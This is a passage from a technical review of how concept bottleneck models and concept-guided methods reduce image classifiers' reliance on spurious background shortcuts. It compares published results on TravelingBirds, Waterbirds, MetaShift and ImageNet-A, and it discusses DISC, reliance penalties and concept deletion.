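Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the Caltech-UCSD photographs (CUB) and pasted them onto scenes from the Places collection. In the training set, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen type of place, so all robins might appear against the sky. They shuffled the assignments for the test set, where all robins might instead stand on grassy plains. TravelingBirds, as the dataset is called, is harder than Waterbirds because no training image shows a species against a different type of background, so methods that rebalance the groups, such as group DRO, have no such images to give more weight.

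| Model | Error on ordinary CUB photographs | Error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models' error on TravelingBirds was 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs. They did slightly worse on ordinary photographs, so the gap wasn't due to better bird recognition in general. They still misclassified about half of the birds in TravelingBirds, at least twice the share on ordinary photographs, though some of this increase may come from the cutting and pasting. The ordinary network classified 37% of the test birds correctly, so it didn't rely on the background alone, which would have made it get almost every bird wrong.

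Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to concepts that many species share. They kept only attributes present in at least ten species, so each one appears in front of at least ten types of place. This explanation is incomplete because the background still predicts every concept perfectly in the TravelingBirds training set. The place identifies the species, and the majority vote gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, although annotators had originally labelled each photograph separately (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026).

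Training on concepts makes the background shortcut more complicated. A network can recognise a species from its background by learning one type of place, but to recognise a hooked beak from the background it must learn ten or more unrelated types. A network biased towards simple rules is then more likely to learn the beak itself, although this is not guaranteed.

The results for the independent bottleneck suggest that the concept detectors partly learned the background. Its label predictor receives no images, so new backgrounds can affect the predicted species only through the concept scores. Its concept error rose from 3.4% on ordinary photographs to 7.2% on TravelingBirds, or from about four wrong concepts per bird to eight. An error of 7.2% is worse than it seems, because most attributes are absent from any given bird. Koh and colleagues report about nine absent attributes for every present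 one, so a detector that always output "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the gain requires a bottleneck. On ordinary photographs, Koh and colleagues tested a network that predicts the concepts and the species separately, instead of predicting the species from the concepts. It had the lowest error, 16.2%, but they left it out of the background test. Including it would have helped separate the effect of the concept labels from that of the bottleneck.

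### Masking the named part

The misplaced attribution maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* came from training images where the models had predicted the concept correctly. Joint and independent bottlenecks gave similar maps, so joint training can't be the only cause. The researchers suspect that existing attribution methods may be unsuitable for bottleneck models.

They also ran a test that needs no maps, using knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis on a scale that the study reduced to 0–3. They trained each bottleneck on a single concept. The joint models had a root mean square error of 0.44 to 0.50, whereas predictors given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' scores must therefore have contained information beyond the concept, which is another case of leakage. The independent models did about as well as the predictors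 given true values.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, masked parts of the image. A detector for tail colour should respond when they black out the tail and should not respond when they black out the head. Write $g_j(x)$ for the score of concept $j$ on picture $x$, $m_j(x)$ for the picture with that concept's region masked, and $S_j$ for the concepts whose regions do not overlap with it. The two measures are

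$$\text{own region}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(m_j(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

$$\text{other regions}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big|g_j(m_i(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

The first should be high and the second low. Raman and colleagues used CUB and a version of the COCO photographs with ten objects as concepts.

| Dataset and model | Own region | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
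| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, masking the named part changed the score barely more than masking an unrelated part. This similarity between the columns is stronger evidence than the low values, which prove little alone because the "red tail" score should stay near zero for a bird without a red tail, whatever the mask covers. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave similar results.

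The two newer designs represent each concept by a vector or a probability distribution instead of a single number. In the masking tests on CUB, both react less than the standard model to masks on unrelated parts, but also less to masks on the named part. These results don't support Raman and colleagues' recommendation of the newer designs. Only the probabilistic model on COCO shows a clearly better ratio between the two reactions than the standard model.

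*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) avoids masking because a mask can itself disturb a network. It measures how much of a concept's attribution falls on the annotated part, and it uses synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. In the five designs tested, concepts were poorly tied to the right regions even when concept and label accuracy were high. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares a post-hoc CBM with an ordinary network under geometric and semantic changes to images. The bottleneck didn't make the classifier consistently more robust, but it changed where the sensitivity appeared.

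### Why the two tests disagree

A detector can do well on TravelingBirds and still fail the masking test. Suppose every species with a white tail also has a white breast. A "white tail" detector that uses only the breast is right about all of these birds, even when the background changes, because the breast is still in the picture. But it fails the masking test because masking the tail does not affect its score.

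The labels encourage this, because a photograph can carry the label "white tail" even when a branch hides the tail. To fit such photographs, the detector has to infer the tail from something else. Raman and colleagues also prove that a detector can be accurate without looking at its concept at all. Suppose $s$ facts about other concepts each determine the concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and each fact holds in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. A detector that reads only those other concepts can then have an error of at most

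$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.3$ and ten such facts, the bound is about 8%. The true error could be higher, because the second term treats the facts as independent and bird attributes are not.

Raman and colleagues regard this as a problem of explanation, separate from spurious correlations. That is reasonable for the species label, since the breast is legitimate evidence of the species. But the breast is a shortcut for the concept "white tail", and it will mislead the detector about any bird with a white breast and a dark tail. Raman and colleagues found that detectors became more consistent when the training set contained more combinations of concepts.

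### Labels from a vision-language model

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, directly measured how much background information remains in the concept scores. They used Waterbirds and the 112 CUB attributes, none of which describes a background, and trained a probe to predict whether the background was land or water. Compared with 50% expected by chance, the probe was right for 90.1% of the images with an ordinary network, 72.8% with a post-hoc CBM built on CLIP, and 53.0% with a bottleneck trained on the human concept labels.

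Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the bottlenecks. CLIP may have learned to associate birds' features with their usual surroundings, or its soft scores may pass on more unintended information than the other model's hard scores. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both respects.

Human concept labels probably protect better on Waterbirds than on TravelingBirds because the backgrounds contain less information about the species. Water in a picture does little to narrow down which of 200 species it shows, so it is of little use to a detector for black wings. The concept labels also usually differ between species, so training on them is close to training on species labels, whereas ordinary training on Waterbirds uses only two classes. Training an ordinary network on the 200 species, then sorting its predictions into waterbirds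 and landbirds, would show how much of the protection depends on the concepts.

To avoid the cost of human labels, Kim and colleagues automated the process:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists visual attributes for each class.
2. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, describes each training image in a sentence. Keywords that correlate strongly with the label count as possible shortcuts, and the researchers remove attributes that resemble them. On Waterbirds, "tree" and "water" were among these keywords.
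3. LLaVA answers a yes-or-no question about each remaining attribute in each image, and these answers become the concept labels for an independently trained bottleneck.

The paper tests the method on three datasets. In its version of MetaShift, the training images show cats on beds and sofas and dogs near benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals near shelves. ImageNet-Opener contains images of letter openers and can openers, and most of the can openers in the training images appear with a can. The table gives what the paper calls worst-group accuracy.

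| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | ImageNet-Opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 55.0% | 64.1% | 82.5% |
| Bottleneck with LLaVA's labels | 83.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Bottleneck with human labels | 85.0% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

Training with LLaVA's labels gave large gains over ordinary training on all three datasets. Group DRO did even better on Waterbirds, which has conflicting training images, but not on MetaShift, where no training image shows either animal near a shelf.

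The last column needs some caution. It gives accuracy on a fixed group, can openers without a can, and the model's 90.0% on that group exceeds its average of 86.1%, so some other group must have done worse. After noticing that LLaVA called openers wooden when they lay on wooden tables, the researchers also had it answer the questions about two attributes again with the background removed, and accuracy on the group rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. Their own scores on this group are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a group of only 40 images. In a group of that size, the ten-point gain would amount to four images.

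When Kim and colleagues used LLaVA to label the 112 CUB attributes, it found 92% of the attributes marked present in the human labels, but only 21% of its "yes" answers matched those labels. A bottleneck trained on LLaVA's labels still reached 80.8% accuracy in the worst group, four points below a bottleneck trained on the human labels. Average accuracy fell much more, from 98.4% to 83.8%. If labels this inaccurate give nearly the same protection against the background, the protection may not depend much on whether each detector has learned the concept it is named after.

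The shortcut also affects LLaVA. When the researchers asked it directly whether a bird was a waterbird or a landbird, it correctly classified only 4% of the landbirds on water. Questions about individual attributes apparently produced more useful labels, although the bottleneck model was also trained on the true class labels.

### Scoring regions separately

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, try to tie each concept to a place in the image. CLIP first selects the concepts that best match the picture, and two other pre-trained models find and cut out the regions that show them. The classifier computes concept scores $z_i$ for each region $i$ and combines them into a score for class $y$:

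$$\ell_y=\sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,(w_y^\top z_i+b_y)$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ add up to 1 and determine how much each region counts. An extra loss keeps the concept scores close to CLIP's. If the bird and the water are in different regions, the model can give the water little weight.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds and on Pawrious, a set of synthetic dog images with snow or jungle as the shortcut.

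| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Region-based bottleneck | 85.7% | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| Group DRO | 96.0% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 94.2% | 92.9% | – |

On Pawrious, the region-based model matched group DRO without using group labels in its training loss. On Waterbirds, it was 14 points worse than group DRO, and its gain over ordinary training depends on which baseline score is used. Sagawa and colleagues measured the 60.0% in the table with standard settings. Kim and colleagues got 72.6% by stopping ordinary training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, and the region-based model shows no gain over that score.

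The researchers also tested the model on Waterbirds with parts removed. These tests used a different underlying network, with which the full model reached 71.3% accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy fell to 66.5% when every region had the same weight and to 68.7% when the whole image was used as a single region. Removing the loss that ties the scores to the named concepts did not lower accuracy, which was 72.0%. The benefit therefore comes from selecting regions and does not require concept scores that match their names, though the names still guide which regions are cut out.

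The model also still encoded background information. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested it on only the parts of the image outside the selected regions, its accuracy was above 90% in two of the four groups and below 35% in the other two, a pattern that a classifier relying on the background would produce. Weighting regions can keep this information from affecting a prediction, but only if the segmentation separates the object from the shortcut.

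### Concepts that language models choose

When a language model writes the concept list, it can include the shortcut as a concept. The standard recipe for label-free CBMs has GPT-3 list a class's important features and also the things most commonly seen around it. For can openers, the resulting list included "a can", which was one of the two concepts with the largest weights for the class. The CBM tended to misclassify can openers shown without a can.

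Kim and colleagues' filter removes only some of these concepts. It deleted "a can" but kept "a kitchen", "a fridge" and "a counter", and the bottleneck detected a counter in every can opener image that it classified correctly. On Waterbirds, the filter removed "a beach or ocean scene" but also "a green body color", which describes the bird. Shortcuts and real features both correlate with the label, so that correlation cannot be used to separate them.

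Tapli and colleagues, who had also obtained high accuracy with terms from Roman law as "concepts", propose checking before training whether a list suits the dataset. They compute how strongly each concept matches the images and prefer lists whose matches concentrate on a few concepts. This should expose irrelevant terms but not shortcuts such as "water background", which is highly relevant to pictures of waterbirds and would probably score well.

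In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) first find recurring patterns in a network's activations, select the few needed for the task, and name them only afterwards. They warn that even a well-named concept may track a spurious correlation. They recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests two kinds of bottleneck model on waterbirds and landbirds, using a concept list that describes both birds and backgrounds. Retraining the models on the bird concepts alone raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 points. Deleting the background weights without retraining had mixed effects. In one model, accuracy rose by 40 points for landbirds on water but fell by 23 points for waterbirds on land and by 53 points for waterbirds on water. The label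 predictor had relied on the background and had learned too little about the birds to classify them well without it.

### Human labels and automatic names

Three of the models that Kim and colleagues tested on Waterbirds use the same 112 attributes, so they can be roughly compared. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with human labels and 80.8% with LLaVA's, but only 31.6% for a post-hoc CBM that compared images with the attributes' names in CLIP. Labelling the training images therefore seems to matter more than whether the labels come from people or LLaVA. The post-hoc model uses a different underlying network, which may explain part of the gap.

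Human labels mainly improved average accuracy, which was almost 15 points higher than with LLaVA's labels. They also make it possible to measure whether a detector is right, which can't be done with only a concept's name. The masking results on CUB show that human labels don't ensure that the detector uses the named part. Labelling each photograph might help more with this than using one list per species. Automatic labels are cheap, but LLaVA still took about 295 hours on two graphics processors to answer questions about 428 attributes in the 5,914 Waterbirds images that it labelled.

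If developers already know the shortcut, labelling it directly may be a better use of effort than labelling concepts. On Waterbirds, group DRO used the class label and one background label per training image and reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, six points more than the bottleneck model with 112 human concept labels. However, this approach requires training images that conflict with the shortcut. TravelingBirds has no such images, and concept labels reduced the error there by about 14 points.

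## Steering ordinary networks with concepts

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the intended feature too. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained ordinary networks on three versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on birds against land or water and on birds against plain grey.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, land or water | Worst group, grey |
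|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without images of waterbirds on land. Against a grey background, it still recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data, so it must have learned what the birds look like, but the background had more influence on its output. All three networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which may account for part of this ability.

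Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A linear classifier fitted to those networks' activations on balanced pictures could still identify the bottom image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did less well when the bottom image was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

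If a network already contains both features, developers can keep it and change how much each feature affects its predictions. Several methods use concepts to do this, including LCRReg, which was tested on generated images.

### Mixing in concept images

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, introduced DISC, which searches for the shortcut automatically. It uses a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bamboo", "bed" and "stripes", each with 200 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method has three steps:

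1. An ordinarily trained network processes the training images. A clustering algorithm then divides each class into two or three clusters, based on the network's activations and predictions. One cluster from each class together form an *environment*.
2. DISC computes a concept vector for each concept and measures how strongly each environment pushes the network to associate that concept with a class. A concept whose influence varies between environments counts as a likely shortcut.
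3. DISC blends pictures of the suspected shortcuts into images of the other classes and leaves the labels unchanged. If "bed" is suspicious for cats, beds appear in pictures of dogs.

The second and third steps repeat throughout training, because a network that stops using one shortcut may start using another.

For the second step, let $\Delta_j$ be the change that a training step on environment $j$ alone would make to the last-layer weights of the class most associated with concept $i$. The *concept sensitivity* is

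$$S_i=\mathrm{Var}_j\,\langle v_i,\Delta_j\rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the concept vector. Suppose there are two environments, one with mostly indoor cats and one with mostly outdoor cats. If they move the "cat" weights toward "bed" by 0.8 and 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.09. If both move the weights toward "pointed ears" by 0.5, the sensitivity is zero. DISC then draws concept pictures in proportion to $S_i$ and blends each one, $x_c$, with a training image $x$:

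$$x'=\mu x+(1-\mu)x_c$$

The share $\mu$ is random and averages one half.

This procedure can only find a shortcut whose link to the label varies within the training set. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat lies on a bed, nothing in the data distinguishes the bed from the cat. DISC would also wrongly flag a legitimate feature, such as visible paws, as a possible shortcut if it were common in one cluster and rare in another.

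Wu and colleagues compared DISC with methods that use no concepts, including group DRO and the method from *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains a second network with more weight on the images the first one got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its second-to-last row shows a version of DISC that chooses the concept pictures at random.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
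| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary training with data augmentation | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 64.6% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 66.0% |
| DISC with random concepts | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| DISC | 88.7% | 73.5% |

Most of DISC's gain on Waterbirds does not depend on finding the right concepts, since random ones give 85.9%. Wu and colleagues also used group labels to give the small groups more weight on this dataset, and that weighting alone reached 76.2% in their comparison. Even the random choice was informed, because they had restricted the bank to colours, textures and natural scenes before training, so a random picture from it may well show a forest or a lake.

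The choice of concepts matters more on MetaShift, where random concepts did no better than ordinary augmentation. The full method reached 72.6% in the ablation study, so choosing concepts by sensitivity added about eight points. Part of the difference may be because random concepts did harm. The MetaShift bank also covers household objects and animals, including "cat" and "dog", and blending a cat into a dog picture would make the label misleading. Wu and colleagues filter the bank for relevance, but that would probably not remove the two animals being classified.

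DISC works even when its concept bank lacks the exact name of the shortcut. When Wu and colleagues deleted "sofa" and "bed" from the bank, DISC selected "fireplace" and "bedrooms" instead, and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell by only 0.2 points. On Waterbirds, deleting "bamboo" and "forest" lowered it by 0.9 points. A concept on DISC's list may therefore only resemble the real shortcut.

On satellite photographs grouped by world region, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.3% to 36.1%. Ordinary training with augmentation reached 35.7%, so concepts added only 0.4 percentage points. On MetaShift, Kim, Wang and Qiu's bottleneck, trained with LLaVA's labels, has since reached 78.0%, which is higher than DISC's result.

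### Penalising reliance on the background

DISC fails when the shortcut and the label always agree. Fel and colleagues address this case by assuming that a person has already identified the shortcut. Their reliance penalty is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2\big]$, with the unwanted concept's vector $v$ scaled to length 1. If the part of the network after the activations $z$ is a linear readout, $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+b$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so the penalty becomes

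$$\lambda\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$$

and vanishes only when the weights are at right angles to the concept vector. In that case the readout also ignores the concept, because a change of size $\delta$ in the concept moves the score by

$$s(z+\delta v)-s(z)=\delta\,\langle w,v\rangle$$

For example, let $z=(z_1,z_2)$, where $z_1$ represents the bird and $z_2$ the background, and suppose both equal the label $y$ in every training image. Any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit the data exactly, so the labels alone don't determine which weights to use. The background vector is $(0,1)$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$. Among the exact fits, the penalty is smallest at $w_2=0$, which puts all the weight on the bird.

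Any positive strength $\lambda$ gives the same result in this example. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that if one of the best-fitting linear readouts ignores $v$, training with the penalty selects exactly the best-fitting readouts that ignore it. The result also holds for six other measures of reliance, because all seven are multiples of $\langle w,v\rangle^2$ for a linear readout. One of these, the *shuffle* penalty, replaces an image's position along $v$ with that of another image and squares the change in the score.

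It matters that the penalty uses the gradient of the score and not the gradient of the loss. With a squared loss $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, the loss gradient is $(s-y)w$, and the corresponding penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big]\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$$

This is zero for any readout that fits the training labels exactly, even one that uses only the background.

Fel and colleagues tested the penalty on a version of Waterbirds they built themselves. Its 2,066 training birds all have the background typical of their class, while the 256 test birds each appear on both backgrounds. The network was DINOv2, pretrained on a large collection of other images. When all its weights could change, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with variants of the penalty. Penalising an earlier layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%.

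With the encoder frozen and only the readout learning, all seven penalties exceeded 94%. Methods that remove the background direction from the activations did about as well, so in this setting the benefit comes from knowing the direction and depends little on how it is used. When the encoder can change, it may represent the background along another direction that the penalty doesn't cover, so Fel and colleagues recompute the vector every 100 training steps.

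### Where the concept vector comes from

The background vector came from 64 birds, each shown once on water and once on land. The perfectly confounded training set contains no such pairs, so they provide outside information about how the network's activations change when only the background changes.

For a linear readout, the role of the pairs is easy to see. Let $z_i^{\text{water}}$ and $z_i^{\text{land}}$ be the activations for bird $i$ on the two backgrounds, and $d$ the average difference between them, so that $v=d/\lVert d\rVert$. Then

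$$\langle w,v\rangle=\frac{1}{\lVert d\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\Big[s(z_i^{\text{water}})-s(z_i^{\text{land}})\Big]$$

The penalty is therefore zero exactly when swapping the background leaves the average score of these 64 birds unchanged. In effect, it is a swap test used as a training loss. Developers could compute the same quantity directly from the scores, without a concept vector.

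The pairs don't need class labels, which helps when experts are expensive, but someone has to change the shortcut and leave everything else alone. That is easy with birds cut out of photographs, but much harder with natural pictures of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The validation set also shows every bird on both backgrounds, so tuning any setting on it uses more conflicting images.

How the vector is computed also affects the result. In a comparison with a frozen encoder and fixed penalty strengths, vectors from the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, and those from a linear classifier about 80%, although both used the same balanced examples. In the earlier example, the concept shifts only the first of two activations, while lighting moves both together. The classifier's normal points along $(1,-1)$, while the concept points along $(1,0)$. A readout with weights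 $(1,1)$ is at right angles to the classifier's normal, so it incurs no penalty, even though its score rises by 1 whenever the concept shifts the first activation by 1.

Fel and colleagues place both vectors on one scale. Let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the concept and the activations along $v$, and $V(v)$ the variance of the activations in that direction. They look for the unit vector that maximises

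$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0$, only the correlation matters, and the solution is a least-squares classifier. With $\gamma=1$, the expression equals $\tfrac14\langle v,D\rangle^2$, where $D$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, so the best vector is the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows further, the vector turns toward the direction in which the activations vary most, whether or not the concept causes that variation.

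Worst-group accuracy was only 61–63% at $\gamma=0$. As $\gamma$ increased, accuracy rose quickly, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and then declined. A direction that predicts the background almost perfectly can still be a poor choice if the activations barely vary along it, because the readout can use background information from directions along which they vary more. These results come from one dataset with a single artificial shortcut, so the advantage of the difference of means may be smaller elsewhere.

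A penalty can also depend on context. Fel and colleagues trained a readout to recognise English springers, a breed of dog, by the tongue when it is visible and otherwise by the ears. The concepts came from a second network trained to split the classifier's activations into 300 components, so no one had to annotate the images. Attribution maps and tests that masked parts of the picture both indicated that the classifier followed the rule. These results show that the researchers could control the classifier, but not that the rule makes it more accurate. The same paper applies reliance penalties to chest X-rays, where researchers cannot place the patient on a new background.

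### Concept-guided fine-tuning

Elisha and colleagues don't need to identify the shortcut beforehand, because their loss discourages attribution everywhere outside the concept regions. They obtained these regions with the language model GPT-4o-mini and the segmentation tool GroundedSAM, and discarded any concept that GroundedSAM detected in too few of 30 sample images of the class. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes, or about 3.7 per class.

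Fine-tuning then uses only three images from each of these classes, 1,500 in total. Selecting the concepts requires ten times as many images, but no one has to annotate them. In one experiment, skipping this selection lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 27.9% to 26.0%, so selection helps but is not essential.

ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet contains objects photographed from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. Elisha and colleagues report that their method, using little training data, raised the accuracy of ViT-B, a widely used image network, from 13.3% to 27.8% on ImageNet-A and from 33.3% to 54.3% on ObjectNet.

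But most of the gain doesn't require concepts. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) had already fine-tuned several networks on 1,500 images with masks that separate the whole object from its background. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet. Automatically generated masks worked as well as hand-drawn ones, and often better.

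Elisha and colleagues tested the difference directly by replacing the concept masks with whole-object masks and keeping everything else the same.

| Network and training | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, original | 16.1% | 35.1% | 81.5% |
| ViT-B, whole-object masks | 24.1% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| ViT-B, concept masks | 26.1% | 42.3% | 82.6% |
| DINOv2, original | 17.5% | 36.8% | 83.2% |
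| DINOv2, whole-object masks | 25.9% | 43.2% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2, concept masks | 27.9% | 43.9% | 83.6% |

Whole-object masks account for about 80% of the improvement on ImageNet-A and about 90% on ObjectNet. Concept masks have a clearer benefit on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where whole-object masks lower each network's score by about a point and concept masks don't. A plausible reason is that whole-object masks reward attention to every part of the object, including parts that do little to identify its class.

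The paper's ImageNet-A figures for ViT-B are inconsistent. The model's original accuracy is 13.3% in the main results and 16.1% in the comparison of masks. Its accuracy after concept-guided fine-tuning is 27.8% in the main results, 26.1% in the comparison of masks and 24.1% in a study that removes one part of the loss at a time. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these gaps, since the standard deviation over five runs was 0.14 points in the main results. If the lowest figure is right, concept masks were no better than whole-object masks, which also reached 24.1%.

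In the ablation of the loss, removing the term that rewards attribution inside the concept regions left accuracy on ImageNet-A unchanged at 24.1%, while removing the term that penalizes attribution elsewhere lowered it to 19.1%. Most of the loss's benefit on this benchmark therefore comes from suppressing attribution outside the concept regions, although the concept masks still determine where those regions are.

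The gains also extended to the 500 classes that the researchers left out of fine-tuning. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for these classes and by 7.3 for the others. Nobody had listed concepts for the left-out classes, so the networks can't have learned to recognise them from concepts such as "long beak". They more likely learned to ignore backgrounds in general, which networks can also learn from whole-object masks.

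Neither benchmark isolates a shortcut. Their images aren't divided into groups, and a picture in ImageNet-A may be difficult because the object is small, partly hidden or oddly lit. ViT-B also improved on synthetic images of rotated objects, from 39.2% to 46.8% with concept masks and to 46.3% with whole-object masks. These results show that the networks became more robust in general, but they don't measure how much less the networks rely on any particular background.

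### What methods without concepts need

Methods that use no concepts also need information beyond the class labels. The table compares the requirements.

| Method | Additional information | Where the shortcut must vary |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training image | Training images |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation images, for tuning | Training images |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set of images with balanced groups | The small set |
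| DISC | A concept bank and a choice of categories; group labels on Waterbirds | Training images |
| Reliance penalty | Examples with and without the shortcut | The examples |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | A language model and a segmentation tool | Nowhere, if the shortcut lies outside the concept regions |

Group DRO requires the most labels. Nguyen (2022) says in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that it can also overfit small groups. Sagawa and colleagues explain that strong regularisation is necessary because once a large network fits every training image, its loss is close to zero in all groups. Minimising the worst group's loss then has no further effect, and accuracy on new images from that group remains poor.

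Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training because it assumes that the first network's mistakes are mostly conflicting images. This works on Waterbirds, which contains such images. It cannot work under perfect confounding, because none of the first network's mistakes would then reveal the shortcut.

Deep Feature Reweighting, also called last-layer retraining, follows from the experiment with grey backgrounds. It retrains only the last layer, using a balanced set of images. Because the other layers stay frozen, this amounts to a logistic regression and takes minutes even for a large network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training images for the balanced set worked considerably less well than using new ones.

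The approach depends on the last layer still containing the intended feature. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer. Fitting the new classifier to features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A reliance penalty on a frozen last layer has the same weakness, because it can reduce the influence of the background but can't restore discarded information about the bird.

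On the standard version of Waterbirds, methods that don't use concepts do at least as well as those that do. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Group DRO reached 90.6%, two percentage points above DISC, and both used group labels. Last-layer retraining reached 92.9% in Eisenberg and colleagues' comparison. Fel and colleagues reported higher figures, but they used a different version of the dataset and a stronger pre-trained network, so their figures aren't evidence that a reliance penalty would beat either method.

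The ranking changes on MetaShift, where the training set has no pictures of animals near shelves for group DRO and Just Train Twice to emphasise. DISC creates new combinations by blending beds and sofas into pictures of dogs, and it beat both methods by more than seven points. Concepts seem most useful when they add combinations that the training set lacks.

That makes the source of the new combinations as important as the method. Fel and colleagues' 64 pairs show birds of known species on both backgrounds, so adding class labels would turn them into a small balanced set of the kind used for last-layer retraining. Comparing the penalty with last-layer retraining on those 128 images would show whether the penalty makes better use of them. If the two did equally well, the penalty's remaining advantage would be that it does not need the 64 class labels.

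## Studies in which people or language models name the unwanted concepts

DISC searches for suspicious concepts automatically, while a reliance penalty works only if someone already knows the shortcut. Developers can also show a person the names or example patches of the concepts that a trained model uses, and ask which concepts seem irrelevant to the task. They then delete those concepts by setting their weights to zero, and may retrain the model without them. The person doesn't have to label any images, and a language model can take the person's place if the concepts have names.

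### Deleting concepts from post-hoc CBMs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tested deleting concepts on shortcuts they already knew. They built ten scenarios from MetaShift, each with a shortcut for one class. In one, every training image of a table also shows a dog, but the test images of tables don't. Setting the shortcut concept's weight to zero raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6% on average. Accuracy reached 75.0% when they also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep the total positive weight constant. For example, if "dog" has a weight of 3 and two other concepts have weights of 1, deleting "dog" raises the other two to 2.5 each. Without this rescaling, the class loses much of its score, and the model predicts other classes too often. Fine-tuning on images like those in the test set gave an accuracy of 85.9%.

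Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, then edited models in nine scenarios. In each scenario, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but no accuracy figures. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain depended on which concepts the volunteers chose. A search that used test images to pick the best deletions reached 74.0%. These figures leave out the other classes, where the edits may have caused errors.

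Each of the 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average across the scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario. The shortcuts were easy to recognise without expertise. In one scenario, for example, every training image of a keyboard also showed a cat.

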